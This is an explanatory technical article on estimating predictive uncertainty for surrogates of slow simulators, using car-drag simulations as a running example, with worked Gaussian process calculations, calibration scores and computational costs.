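# Predictive uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout, variational autoencoders and Gaussian process regression: assumptions and costs

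## What does it mean for a learned model to report its uncertainty?

Predictive uncertainty is an estimate of how far a model's prediction may lie from the true value, usually given as an error bar or a full probability distribution. Engineers and scientists often want it for a surrogate model, which is a learned model that imitates a slow simulator and is used in its place. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) describes how people usually build one. They choose inputs that fill the range of interest, run the simulator at each, fit the surrogate to the pairs of inputs and outputs, and test its accuracy. If the surrogate isn't accurate enough, they change it or run more simulations.

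Ashton, Fliessbach and colleagues (2024), in *DrivAerML*, simulated the airflow around 500 variants of a generic notchback car, using 16 parameters to vary its shape. A typical simulation took about 40 hours on 1,536 processor cores, or some 61,000 core-hours. A surrogate model trained on such data can predict the aerodynamics of a new shape in seconds. Suppose it predicts a drag coefficient of 0.300 for a shape that nobody has simulated. A designer needs to know whether that figure is likely to be off by 0.002 or by 0.020, because in the second case it may be worth running another 61,000-core-hour simulation to check.

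Three common methods estimate a prediction's uncertainty in quite different ways. Gaussian process regression treats the unknown function as random and computes its distribution from the training examples. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of a trained neural network, repeats the prediction many times and measures the spread of the results. A variational autoencoder generates outputs from random hidden variables, and varying those variables gives a range of outputs.

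The methods use computing time differently, and the phrase "model run" can obscure this. A simulator run is one execution of the original simulation. A training run is one complete fitting of a learned model to its training set. A forward pass is one evaluation of a trained network on one input. Baker, Challenor and Eames (2019) mean simulator runs when they write, in *Predicting the Output From a Stochastic Computer Model*, that some simulators need substantially more "computer model runs". The "model runs" in *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) are also simulator runs; the study used 500, 80% of them for training. It needed a separate Gaussian process for each output of interest, so the number of training runs depended on the number of outputs, not on the 500 simulator runs. In the car example, a hundred extra forward passes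 would take minutes, while a hundred extra simulator runs would take about six million core-hours.

One simulator run can yield a single training example, such as the drag of a whole car, or many, such as the pressure at every point on the car's surface. A million surface pressures from the same run are far from independent.

### Where the error comes from

A method with error bars computes a predictive distribution $p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})$, which is the model's probability distribution for the output $y$ at a new input $x$ after training on the data $\mathcal{D}$. The point prediction is usually the mean of this distribution, and the error bar summarises its width. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a machine bearing with a predicted remaining life of 120 ± 15 weeks. If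 that is a 95% interval and the distribution is Gaussian, the 15 weeks are 1.96 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 7.7 weeks.

Such a distribution is not guaranteed to match reality. It reflects the assumptions and design choices behind the model, as Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) stress in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. The only way to test it is to compare it with outside data.

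Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, separate three reasons why a prediction can miss:

- Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outputs. The same input gives different outputs on different occasions, so even a perfect model could only give the odds, and more data of the same kind would not help.
- Limited data leave open which model is the best one in the chosen family, meaning the set of functions that the method is able to produce. This is the usual sense of epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it.
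- The family may not contain the true function at all. A straight line fitted to a curve goes on missing it however many points the fit uses. Statisticians call such a model misspecified.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman also count misspecification as epistemic uncertainty, since a better choice of model family would remove it. In practice it needs separate treatment, because most methods assume that the family contains the truth and so leave this error out of the error bar. Whether variation counts as noise or ignorance also depends on how the problem is set up. Suppose the surrogate's inputs omit a shape parameter that affects drag. Two cars with identical inputs can then have different drag, and the surrogate cannot distinguish that difference from noise. If the engineer adds the parameter, the surrogate can learn how it affects drag.

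A deterministic simulator has no aleatoric uncertainty because it always returns the same output for the same input. Any error in the surrogate therefore comes from limited data, misspecification or a fit that went wrong. Some simulators only come close to this. The airflow that Ashton and colleagues simulated is turbulent, so they averaged it over time and stopped each simulation once the statistical error in drag had fallen to ±1.5 drag counts (one count is 0.001 in the drag coefficient). The remaining scatter is the closest thing to noise in their drag figures. Stochastic simulators, which include some models of epidemics, do have aleatoric uncertainty because their outputs differ from run to run at identical inputs.

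Epistemic uncertainty is defined as the part that more data can reduce, but the data have to come from the right inputs. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example. A hidden coin flip fixes the output at input 1, and all the training data come from input 0, where the outputs are unrelated coin flips. A million observations at input 0 do not reduce the uncertainty about the output at input 1, but one observation at input 1 removes it. Real problems are rarely this extreme, but all 500 cars in DrivAerML are notchbacks, and adding another 500 notchbacks might barely improve predictions about an estate car.

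### Averaging over the models that fit

Bayesian inference is the standard recipe for turning limited data into a predictive distribution. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown quantities in the model, for example the weights of a neural network. The prior $p(\theta)$ expresses which values are plausible before any data arrive. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the observed data if $\theta$ were correct. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over $\theta$ after taking the data into account:

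$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

The prediction then averages over all values of $\theta$, weighting each by its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta.$$

If the models that fit the training data agree at $x$, this distribution is narrow. If they disagree there, it widens. Nemani and colleagues use the law of total variance to separate the two contributions:

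$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big[\mathbb{E}(y \mid x, \theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ follows the posterior. The first term is the average noise, the aleatoric part. The second is the disagreement between models, the epistemic part. Suppose three equally probable models predict a drag of 296, 300 and 304 counts, each with a noise standard deviation of 1.5 counts. The aleatoric variance is 2.25 and the epistemic variance is about 10.7, which makes the total standard deviation about 3.6 counts, most of it open to reduction by further simulations.

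The total uncertainty alone does not show how much of it is epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a coin: the predicted probability of heads is one half if the coin is known to be fair, and also one half if its bias is completely unknown. Ordinary training loses the epistemic term because it keeps only the best-fitting $\theta$. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) treats this as a posterior concentrated at a single point.

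Even the full Bayesian calculation covers only the models in the family, which can be a serious gap for surrogates of deterministic simulators. *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (Swinburne and Perez, 2024) analyses misspecified surrogates with far more training examples than parameters, and applies the analysis mainly to surrogates of quantum-chemistry calculations. The posterior variance of the parameters shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of examples, so the error bars go to zero as simulator runs are added. The errors remain, because no single choice of parameters can match all the examples.

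### Approximating the posterior

A neural network may have millions of weights, and nobody can compute the integral over all of them exactly. Variational inference replaces the posterior by the closest member $q(\theta)$ of a simpler family of distributions, for instance one independent Gaussian per weight. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta) \,\|\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\big) = \int q(\theta) \log \frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}\, d\theta,$$

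which is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The formula contains the very posterior that is out of reach, so direct minimisation is impossible. Variational inference instead maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta) \,\|\, p(\theta)\big).$$

The first term is the expected fit to the data, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. Neither needs the posterior. Substituting Bayes' rule into the divergence gives

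$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{ELBO}(q) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta) \,\|\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\big).$$

The left side, the log of the "evidence", does not depend on $q$, so raising the ELBO by changing $q$ lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The divergence is never negative, so the ELBO can never exceed the log evidence, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound.

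If the simple family does not contain the true posterior, some divergence always remains, and the approximation tends to be too narrow. The integral is weighted by $q$, so the divergence penalizes $q$ heavily for putting probability on values that the posterior rules out, but only lightly for missing a plausible region entirely. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, write that common variational approximations for neural networks usually settle around one group of good weight settings, ignore other groups that fit about as well, and so underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

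Deep ensembles are a cruder method, and the one against which the others are usually compared. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starting weights. Each network outputs a mean and a variance. The ensemble's prediction is an equally weighted mixture of the resulting distributions, and the disagreement between their means serves as the epistemic part of the uncertainty. With five networks, this takes five training runs and five forward passes per prediction. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, based on several independent benchmarks. This ranks ensembles relative to other methods, but they can still have faults. Young proves that in some training regimes the disagreement depends on the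 scale of the random starting weights and does not measure the uncertainty that the data leave unresolved.

### Scoring an error bar

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that it is separate from accuracy, so a network can make accurate predictions and still assign them badly wrong probabilities.

The most direct check is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals. Intervals with a nominal level of 95% should contain about 95% of the simulator's results on designs not used in training. Coverage means little without the width of the intervals, since wide enough intervals cover everything. It is also an average, so if 90% of test shapes are ordinary and their intervals always contain the true value, while the other 10% are unusual and their intervals contain it half the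 time, the overall coverage is exactly 95%. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call this average "marginal coverage" and distinguish it from "conditional coverage", which has to hold at (almost) every input.

Some studies use a single number to assess the scale of the error bars. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a comparison on simulated cars, uses the z-RMS, the root mean square of the errors after dividing each by its predicted standard deviation. A value above one means the intervals are too narrow, and a value below one means they are wider than necessary. The study also reports the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error, which is high when larger errors have larger error bars.

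Log-likelihood combines accuracy and calibration. It is the logarithm of the probability density that the model had assigned to the value that turned out to be true. For a Gaussian prediction with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ it is

$$\log p(y \mid x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The first term penalises a large $\sigma$, and the second penalises errors that are large relative to $\sigma$. Log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, meaning no predictive distribution scores higher on average than the true one. Making the error bars too wide or too narrow lowers the expected score.

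In an invented example, three surrogate models predict drag for many new shapes. Each model's errors are Gaussian and centred on zero, and the standard deviation it outputs is the same for every shape.

| Surrogate | Typical error (RMS, counts) | Stated standard deviation (counts) | Full width of 95% interval (counts) | Coverage | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3.9 | 49% | −5.42 |
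| B | 3 | 3 | 11.8 | 95% | −2.52 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 19.6 | 95% | −3.03 |

A and B make identical predictions, with a typical error of about 1%, or 3 counts on a car with 300 counts of drag. A is accurate but overconfident: about half of the true values fall outside its 95% intervals. If A predicts that one shape has 4 counts less drag than another, and the two errors are independent, the difference is nearly three standard deviations according to A's error bars, and a designer would probably take it as real. Based on the true errors, the difference is less than one standard deviation. Even C has a better log-likelihood than A, although C's predictions are worse. B and C have the same coverage and can be distinguished only by interval width and log-likelihood.

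Another score measures how well predicted uncertainty identifies out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike anything in the training set. The tester mixes these with ordinary inputs and flags every input whose predicted uncertainty exceeds a threshold. As the threshold varies, the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of unusual inputs flagged against the share of ordinary inputs flagged by mistake. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unusual input gets a larger error bar than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the error bars, so making them all ten times too small doesn't change it. Surrogate B has good coverage, but it gives an error bar of 3 counts for every shape, so it would score 0.5.

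## How does Gaussian process regression compute an error bar?

Gaussian process regression predicts the output at a new input as a weighted sum of the training outputs. It computes the error bar from the distances between the new input and the training inputs. Nemani and colleagues write that engineers have used the method, also called kriging, as a surrogate for computationally demanding simulations since the early 2000s. The textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* calls it "nearly unbeatable" when the output varies fairly smoothly with the inputs and contains little noise. Many deterministic simulators meet both conditions.

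### A prior over functions

A Gaussian process is a prior over functions, whereas a Bayesian neural network has a prior over its weights. Let $f(x)$ be the simulator's output at input $x$, which is unknown until the simulator is run there. Gaussian process regression treats $f(x)$ as a random variable at every $x$, and assumes that the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution.

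A mean function and a kernel completely determine that distribution. The mean function gives the expected output at each input before any data are observed. Broderick (2026), in *Gaussian Processes for Regression*, notes that software commonly sets it to zero, which is reasonable if the user first subtracts the average of the training outputs. The kernel $k(x, x')$ is the covariance between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$. It describes how much a simulator run at one input helps predict the output at another.

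Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, describe the squared-exponential kernel as probably the most widely used. With $d$ for the distance between the two inputs, it is

$$k(x, x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ is the prior variance of the output at any single input. The length-scale $\ell$ is roughly how far the input has to move before the output can change substantially. The correlation between two outputs is 0.61 when their inputs are one length-scale apart, 0.14 at two length-scales, and 0.01 at three.

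Functions drawn from this prior are extremely smooth, with derivatives of every order. The statistician Michael Stein argued that this is unrealistic for many physical processes and recommended the Matérn kernels, a family with a parameter $\nu$ that controls the smoothness. Rasmussen and Williams single out two members for machine learning:

$$k_{3/2} = \sigma_f^2\left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{3}\,d}{\ell}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\sqrt{3}\,d}{\ell}\right),$$

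$$k_{5/2} = \sigma_f^2\left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{5}\,d}{\ell} + \frac{5d^2}{3\ell^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\sqrt{5}\,d}{\ell}\right).$$

The first corresponds to functions with one mean-square derivative and the second to functions with two. As $\nu$ approaches infinity, the Matérn kernel converges to the squared exponential.

Problems with several inputs usually need a separate length-scale for each, because the output may depend strongly on one input and barely on another. With the 16 shape parameters of the DrivAerML cars as inputs, the model has 18 hyperparameters (the settings of the kernel and the noise): 16 length-scales, the signal variance and the noise variance.

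### From prior to prediction

Suppose there are $n$ training examples, and each observed output is $f(x)$ plus independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$. The training outputs and the unknown value at a new input $x_*$ then have a joint Gaussian distribution. Conditioning it on the observed outputs gives another Gaussian, with mean and variance

$$\mu(x_*) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y,$$

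$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

Here $y$ is the list of training outputs, $K$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The vector $k_*$ contains the kernel values between the new input and each training input. The noise appears only on the diagonal because it is independent across observations.

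The mean is a weighted sum of the training outputs. Training inputs close to $x_*$ tend to get large weights, but the inverse matrix also corrects for redundancy, so two nearly identical simulator runs do not count double. The first term of the variance is the prior variance at $x_*$, and the second is the reduction due to the training data. If $x_*$ is far from all the data, $k_*$ is close to zero and the variance stays close to the prior variance.

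This variance is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The predictive variance for a new noisy observation also includes the aleatoric part, $\sigma_n^2$. With a deterministic simulator, $\sigma_n^2$ can be zero, although Nemani and colleagues describe adding a small constant such as $10^{-6}$ to the matrix's diagonal to keep the inversion numerically stable. For several new inputs, the same formula also gives the covariances between their errors. A designer comparing two similar car shapes needs these covariances because the errors in the two predictions may largely cancel.

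The calculation uses no variational approximation or random sampling. According to the book chapter *Gaussian Processes*, the inference is exact when the observations are noise-free or have additive Gaussian noise. However, it is exact only for the chosen kernel, noise model and hyperparameters.

### A worked example

Take one input variable with training inputs at 0 and 2, a squared-exponential kernel with $\sigma_f^2 = 1$ and $\ell = 1$, and a noise variance of 0.01. The kernel value between the two training inputs is $e^{-2^2/2} = e^{-2} = 0.1353$, so

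$$K + \sigma_n^2 I = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.1353 \\ 0.1353 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.0082 & -0.1351 \\ -0.1351 & 1.0082 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input 1 lies midway between the training inputs. Its kernel value with each is $e^{-1/2} = 0.6065$, and the variance is

$$\sigma^2(1) = 1 - 0.6065^2 \times (1.0082 - 0.1351 - 0.1351 + 1.0082) = 1 - 0.642 = 0.358.$$

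At the training input 0, the kernel values are 1 and 0.1353:

$$\sigma^2(0) = 1 - (1.0082 - 2 \times 0.1351 \times 0.1353 + 1.0082 \times 0.1353^2) = 1 - 0.9901 = 0.0099.$$

At 5, the kernel values are $e^{-12.5}$, which is negligible, and $e^{-4.5} = 0.0111$:

$$\sigma^2(5) = 1 - 1.0082 \times 0.0111^2 = 0.9999.$$

The corresponding standard deviations are 0.10, 0.60 and 1.00. At 0, the error bar is about the size of the noise in the single observation there. At 5, the two observations barely reduce the prior variance. The error bar would also be 1.00 at 50, because the variance can never exceed $\sigma_f^2$. Nemani and colleagues point out that the actual error may keep growing as the input moves away from the data, so even the maximum error bar can be much too small in extreme extrapolation.

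These figures depend heavily on the choice of kernel. The next table keeps the data, the signal variance and the noise variance the same.

| Kernel | Length-scale | Standard deviation at 0 | At 1 | At 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.3 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared exponential | 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Squared exponential | 3 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
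| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

All five rows agree at the training input. One unit away from it, the error bar ranges from 0.11 to 1.00.

### Fitting the hyperparameters

Users rarely know the length-scale in advance, so they estimate it from the training data along with the other hyperparameters. The usual criterion is the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the prior and the noise model together assign to the observed outputs. Its logarithm is

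$$\log p(y \mid X) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, y^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y - \tfrac{1}{2} \log |K + \sigma_n^2 I| - \tfrac{n}{2} \log 2\pi,$$

where $X$ is the set of training inputs and the vertical bars denote the determinant. This is the log evidence of the earlier Bayesian formulas, which a Gaussian process can compute directly and so needs no lower bound. A training run consists of searching for the hyperparameters that make it as large as possible. Every step of the search has to factorise the $n \times n$ matrix, which becomes expensive when $n$ is large.

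The first term measures how well the outputs fit the assumed pattern of correlations. The second penalises flexibility. A short length-scale allows almost any set of outputs, so the probability is spread over many sets and each has a low density. Rasmussen (2016), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, calls this an automatic Occam's razor that avoids overfitting.

The chapter *Regression* in Rasmussen and Williams's book applies the marginal likelihood to simulated data with a true length-scale of 1 and a true noise standard deviation of 0.1. When they fixed the length-scale at 0.3 and refitted the other hyperparameters, the noise estimate fell to 0.00005, and the fitted function swerved sharply to pass through two neighbouring points that differed only by noise. With the length-scale fixed at 3, the noise estimate rose to 0.89, and the fitted function varied so slowly that the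 data looked like scatter around it. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true values than for either alternative. In the second case, the model also attributes real signal to aleatoric uncertainty. If a Gaussian process fitted to a deterministic simulator has a large noise variance, the kernel is a likely cause.

With little data, the marginal likelihood can be a poor guide to the length-scale. Suppose both observed outputs in the worked example are 0.5. The log marginal likelihood is −2.10 for a length-scale of 0.3, −2.06 for 1 and −1.49 for 3. Maximisation picks 3 from these, which gives an error bar of 0.11 at the midpoint. But the data are only 1.8 times as probable under a length-scale of 3 as under 1, which gives an error bar of 0.60. Two equal outputs are weak evidence that the function varies slowly, yet the usual procedure then treats the length-scale as if it were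 certain. The case study *Introduction to Gaussian Processes* describes estimating hyperparameters as "a notoriously challenging problem". Noack, Risser and colleagues (2026), in *gp2Scale*, add that the marginal likelihood has many local maxima for flexible kernels with many hyperparameters, so a local search can stop at the wrong one.

### When the assumptions fail

The error bar is correct if the kernel describes the function's true correlations, the noise is Gaussian with the stated variance, and the hyperparameters are right. Most common kernels, including the squared exponential and Matérn kernels above, are stationary, meaning that the covariance depends only on the separation between two inputs. A stationary kernel assumes that the function is equally smooth and equally variable everywhere. Drag might violate this assumption if it changes gently with the angle of a car's rear window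 until the air stops following the glass, and then changes abruptly.

The formula for $\sigma^2(x_*)$ does not contain $y$, so for fixed hyperparameters the error bar depends on where the training inputs lie and not on the outputs observed there. This is a general property of conditioning a Gaussian distribution. It can be convenient, because an engineer can calculate how much a planned set of simulator runs would narrow the error bars before running the simulator. It also means that a surprising output does not widen the error bars.

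Suppose the outputs at 0 and 2 in the worked example are 3 and −3 instead of 0.5 and 0.5. Under the prior, the difference between the two observations has a standard deviation of 1.32, so a difference of 6 is 4.5 standard deviations from the mean and strong evidence against the model. The predicted mean at the midpoint changes from 0.53 to 0, but the standard deviation stays at 0.60. Only the log marginal likelihood shows the mismatch between the model and the data, dropping from −2.06 to −12.13.

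Refitting the hyperparameters makes the error bars depend indirectly on the observed outputs. If the engineer keeps the length-scale at 1 and rescales the signal and noise variances together, the marginal likelihood is highest when both are 10.3 times larger. That widens the error bars by a factor of 3.2 at every input, even where the function varies little. Corrections after the fit can have the same limitation. *Covariance-Boosted Gaussian Processes for Spatiotemporal Irregularities* (2026) describes one used in models of the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere. The correction multiplies the whole posterior covariance by a single factor, based on a chi-squared measure of how badly the model fits the observations.

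Non-Gaussian noise causes a related problem, because the predicted mean is a weighted sum of the training outputs and one badly wrong output shifts it in proportion to the mistake. If a simulation failed to converge and gave an output at 0 that was 3 too high, the prediction at 0 would rise by 2.97 and the prediction at 1 by 1.6. Neither error bar would change if the hyperparameters stayed fixed.

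A wrong length-scale can damage the prediction, the error bar or both. *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026) separates the effects. Let $\lambda$ be the weights that the wrong kernel assigns to the training outputs, $\lambda_{\mathrm{true}}$ the weights from the true kernel and $\Sigma_{\mathrm{true}}$ the true covariance matrix of the noisy training outputs. The expected squared error of the prediction is

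$$\sigma_{\mathrm{true}}^2(x_*) + (\lambda - \lambda_{\mathrm{true}})^\top\, \Sigma_{\mathrm{true}}\, (\lambda - \lambda_{\mathrm{true}}).$$

The first term is the variance the correct kernel would have given, and the second is the extra error from using the wrong weights.

In the worked example, suppose the true length-scale is 1 and the prediction is at the midpoint. The correct kernel gives each training output a weight of 0.530. If an engineer assumes a length-scale of 3, the weights become 0.522, which raises the expected squared error by only about 0.0001, so it stays at 0.36. But the engineer calculates a variance of 0.012. The error bar is therefore too small by a factor of 5.5, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only 28% of the time.

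If the engineer assumes a length-scale of 0.3 instead, the weights fall to 0.004 and the prediction is almost equal to the prior mean. The expected squared error is 0.99 and the calculated variance is 1.00, so the error bar is about right, but the prediction is far worse than it needs to be. In this example, the length-scale that is too long gives a good prediction with a very inaccurate error bar, which an accuracy test would not detect. *Kernel Model Validation* (2025) observes that research on misspecified kernels has mostly studied the mean function alone. It recommends judging a kernel by the quality of its probabilistic predictions on data left out of training.

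The error bar also depends on how smooth the kernel assumes the function to be. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026) argues that the squared exponential kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel, is by far the most brittle of the common kernels. It assumes an infinitely smooth function of a kind that dense observations in one small interval determine everywhere. Adding more data to that interval therefore shrinks the variance even across large gaps that contain no data. The variance shrinks much less with Matérn kernels. Refitting the hyperparameters doesn't fix this, because the problem is the assumed smoothness, not the length-scale.

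*Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors* (2019) cites more encouraging results for the same kernel. The posterior provably converges to the true function at nearly the best possible rate if a hyperparameter is suited to that function's smoothness. But the paper treats the reliability of the resulting intervals as a separate question. For a surrogate whose error bars matter, a Matérn kernel seems the safer default unless there is good reason to believe the simulator's output is very smooth.

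### Relaxing the assumptions

The most direct remedy for a bad kernel is a richer one. Sums and products of kernels are also kernels, so a user can add a kernel with a long length-scale for the overall trend to one with a short length-scale for local detail. Letting the length-scale vary with the input is harder, because simply replacing $\ell$ by a function $\ell(x)$ in the squared exponential does not in general give a valid covariance. Mark Gibbs derived a version that does. For one input and unit signal variance it is

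$$k(x, x') = \sqrt{\frac{2\,\ell(x)\,\ell(x')}{\ell(x)^2 + \ell(x')^2}}\; \exp\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{\ell(x)^2 + \ell(x')^2}\right).$$

With such a kernel, the error bars can widen quickly near an abrupt change and slowly elsewhere. Rasmussen and Williams warn that the square-root factor makes the covariance drop sharply on moving from a region with a short length-scale to one with a long length-scale. Noack and colleagues use kernels in which both the length-scale and the signal variance depend on the input. However, a few dozen simulator runs may not be enough to determine a whole length-scale function.

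Transforming the inputs achieves something similar with a standard kernel. The user maps $x$ to a new variable $u(x)$ that stretches the regions where the output changes quickly, and applies a stationary kernel to $u$. Sampson and Guttorp did this in 1992 to model solar radiation in southwestern British Columbia. A transformation is a simple way to include an engineer's knowledge that drag changes abruptly near a certain window angle, but without that knowledge the transformation must also be estimated.

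When the noise varies across inputs, a second Gaussian process can model the logarithm of the noise variance. *Observation-Specific Uncertainty Modeling for Latent-Variable Regression in High-Dimensional Analytical Data* (2026) takes this approach, following earlier work by Goldberg, Kersting and their colleagues. The posterior for the second process has no closed form, so the paper approximates it with a Gaussian centred on its most probable value.

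Averaging predictions over the whole posterior of the hyperparameters, instead of using only their best values, addresses the false certainty about the length-scale. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each hyperparameter setting in proportion to its probability, can supply the settings to average over. Noack and colleagues use a version of it to train their models.

The effect can be large. In the worked example with both outputs equal to 0.5, suppose the length-scales 0.3, 1 and 3 are equally probable before the data are seen. Their probabilities given the data are 26%, 27% and 47%. The law of total variance then gives a standard deviation of 0.64 at the midpoint, compared with 0.11 for the best-fitting length-scale alone. With outputs of 3 and −3, the two shorter length-scales have almost all the probability, and the standard deviation rises to 0.93. The observed outputs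 therefore affect the error bar when the hyperparameters are uncertain.

Averaging still covers only the settings of one kernel. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) changes the inference to target the quality of the predictive distribution instead of the usual posterior over functions. In the paper's experiments on synthetic and real data, this gave better calibrated predictions than standard Gaussian processes when the model was misspecified. Computing the new posterior directly is intractable, so the method uses a reduced formulation and sampling, and has no closed-form error bar.

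## Why does a Gaussian process become expensive as the set of simulations grows?

A Gaussian process keeps every training example and compares each one with all the others. The formulas for its mean and error bar therefore contain the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column per example. Doubling the number of examples, $n$, quadruples the number of entries in that matrix and multiplies the work of inverting it by eight.

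### The cost of a fit and of a prediction

Training begins by filling the $n \times n$ matrix $K + \sigma_n^2 I$. Most software then computes its Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix $L$ with $LL^\top = K + \sigma_n^2 I$, in about $n^3/3$ arithmetic operations. Given $L$, solving for the weights takes order $n^2$ operations and computing the log determinant takes order $n$. The hyperparameter search repeats all of these steps each time it updates the hyperparameters.

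The next table assumes double precision (8 bytes per number), a processor that sustains $10^{12}$ operations per second, and a search with 100 steps. The table leaves out the work of computing the gradients that most optimisers need, which is of the same order.

| Training examples | Memory for the matrix | Operations per factorisation | Time per factorisation | Time for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
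| 10,000 | 800 MB | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 0.3 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 100,000 | 80 GB | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 5.6 minutes | 9.3 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 8 TB | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.9 days | 1.1 years |

Memory is often a harder limit than computing time, because a calculation that doesn't fit in memory can't run. Gravely, Ristić and Barker (2026), in *ASTRAL*, trained Gaussian processes on a laptop with a fast graphics chip and ran out of memory at about 30,000 examples. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) puts the practical limit of exact inference at about 10,000.

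Prediction takes much less computation than training, but calculating the error bar takes far more than calculating the prediction it accompanies. Scheidegger's comparison shows that the mean at a new input takes order $n$ operations and the variance takes order $n^2$. With a million examples and the processor assumed above, the mean takes about a microsecond and the variance about a second, so error bars for a million candidate designs would take more than eleven days. Software can shorten this by computing and storing part of the variance calculation in advance.

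### Why simulated training sets get so large

A surrogate that predicts the drag of a whole car from the 500 simulations of Ashton and colleagues needs little memory or computation. Its matrix takes up 2 MB, and factorising it once takes about 40 million operations. Simulated training sets grow beyond this manageable size in three ways.

The simplest reason a set of simulations grows large is that people can run a simulator as often as their computing resources allow. If one run takes a minute on one processor core, a thousand cores produce 100,000 training examples in under two hours.

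Extra inputs also require more simulations. Trying just two values of each of the 16 shape parameters, in every combination, would take 65,536 simulations, and three values would take about 43 million. Nobody runs every combination in practice, but the number of simulations needed to cover the input space still grows exponentially with the number of inputs unless the output depends on only a few of them. Gravely and colleagues tested this on artificial functions of one to five inputs. With the number of training examples fixed, the error rose with each added input, while the training time barely changed.

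Third, one run may yield many outputs. Suppose a simulator produces a time series of 100 steps, and the user treats time as another input so that a single Gaussian process can predict the whole series. A thousand runs then give 100,000 rows of training data, and the matrix grows from 8 MB to 80 GB. A million surface pressures from each of the 500 cars would give 500 million rows and a matrix of two million terabytes.

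### Exploiting a shared output grid

If every run reports its outputs at the same 100 times, most of that growth is avoidable. Suppose the covariance between the output at input $x$ and time $t$ and the output at $x'$ and $t'$ is a product, $k(x, x')\,c(t, t')$. Statisticians call such a covariance separable. The full matrix is then the Kronecker product $K \otimes C$, in which a copy of the 100 × 100 time matrix $C$, multiplied by the corresponding entry of the 1,000 × 1,000 input matrix $K$, replaces each entry of $K$. Its inverse has the same structure:

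$$(K \otimes C)^{-1} = K^{-1} \otimes C^{-1}.$$

The software only has to factorise the two small matrices, which takes about 3.3 × 10⁸ operations instead of 3.3 × 10¹⁴. Independent noise breaks the product form, but the eigenvectors of the two small matrices still give the answer without using the large one. Missing outputs are a bigger problem, because the identity no longer applies if the grid is incomplete, for example when a run crashes at step 60.

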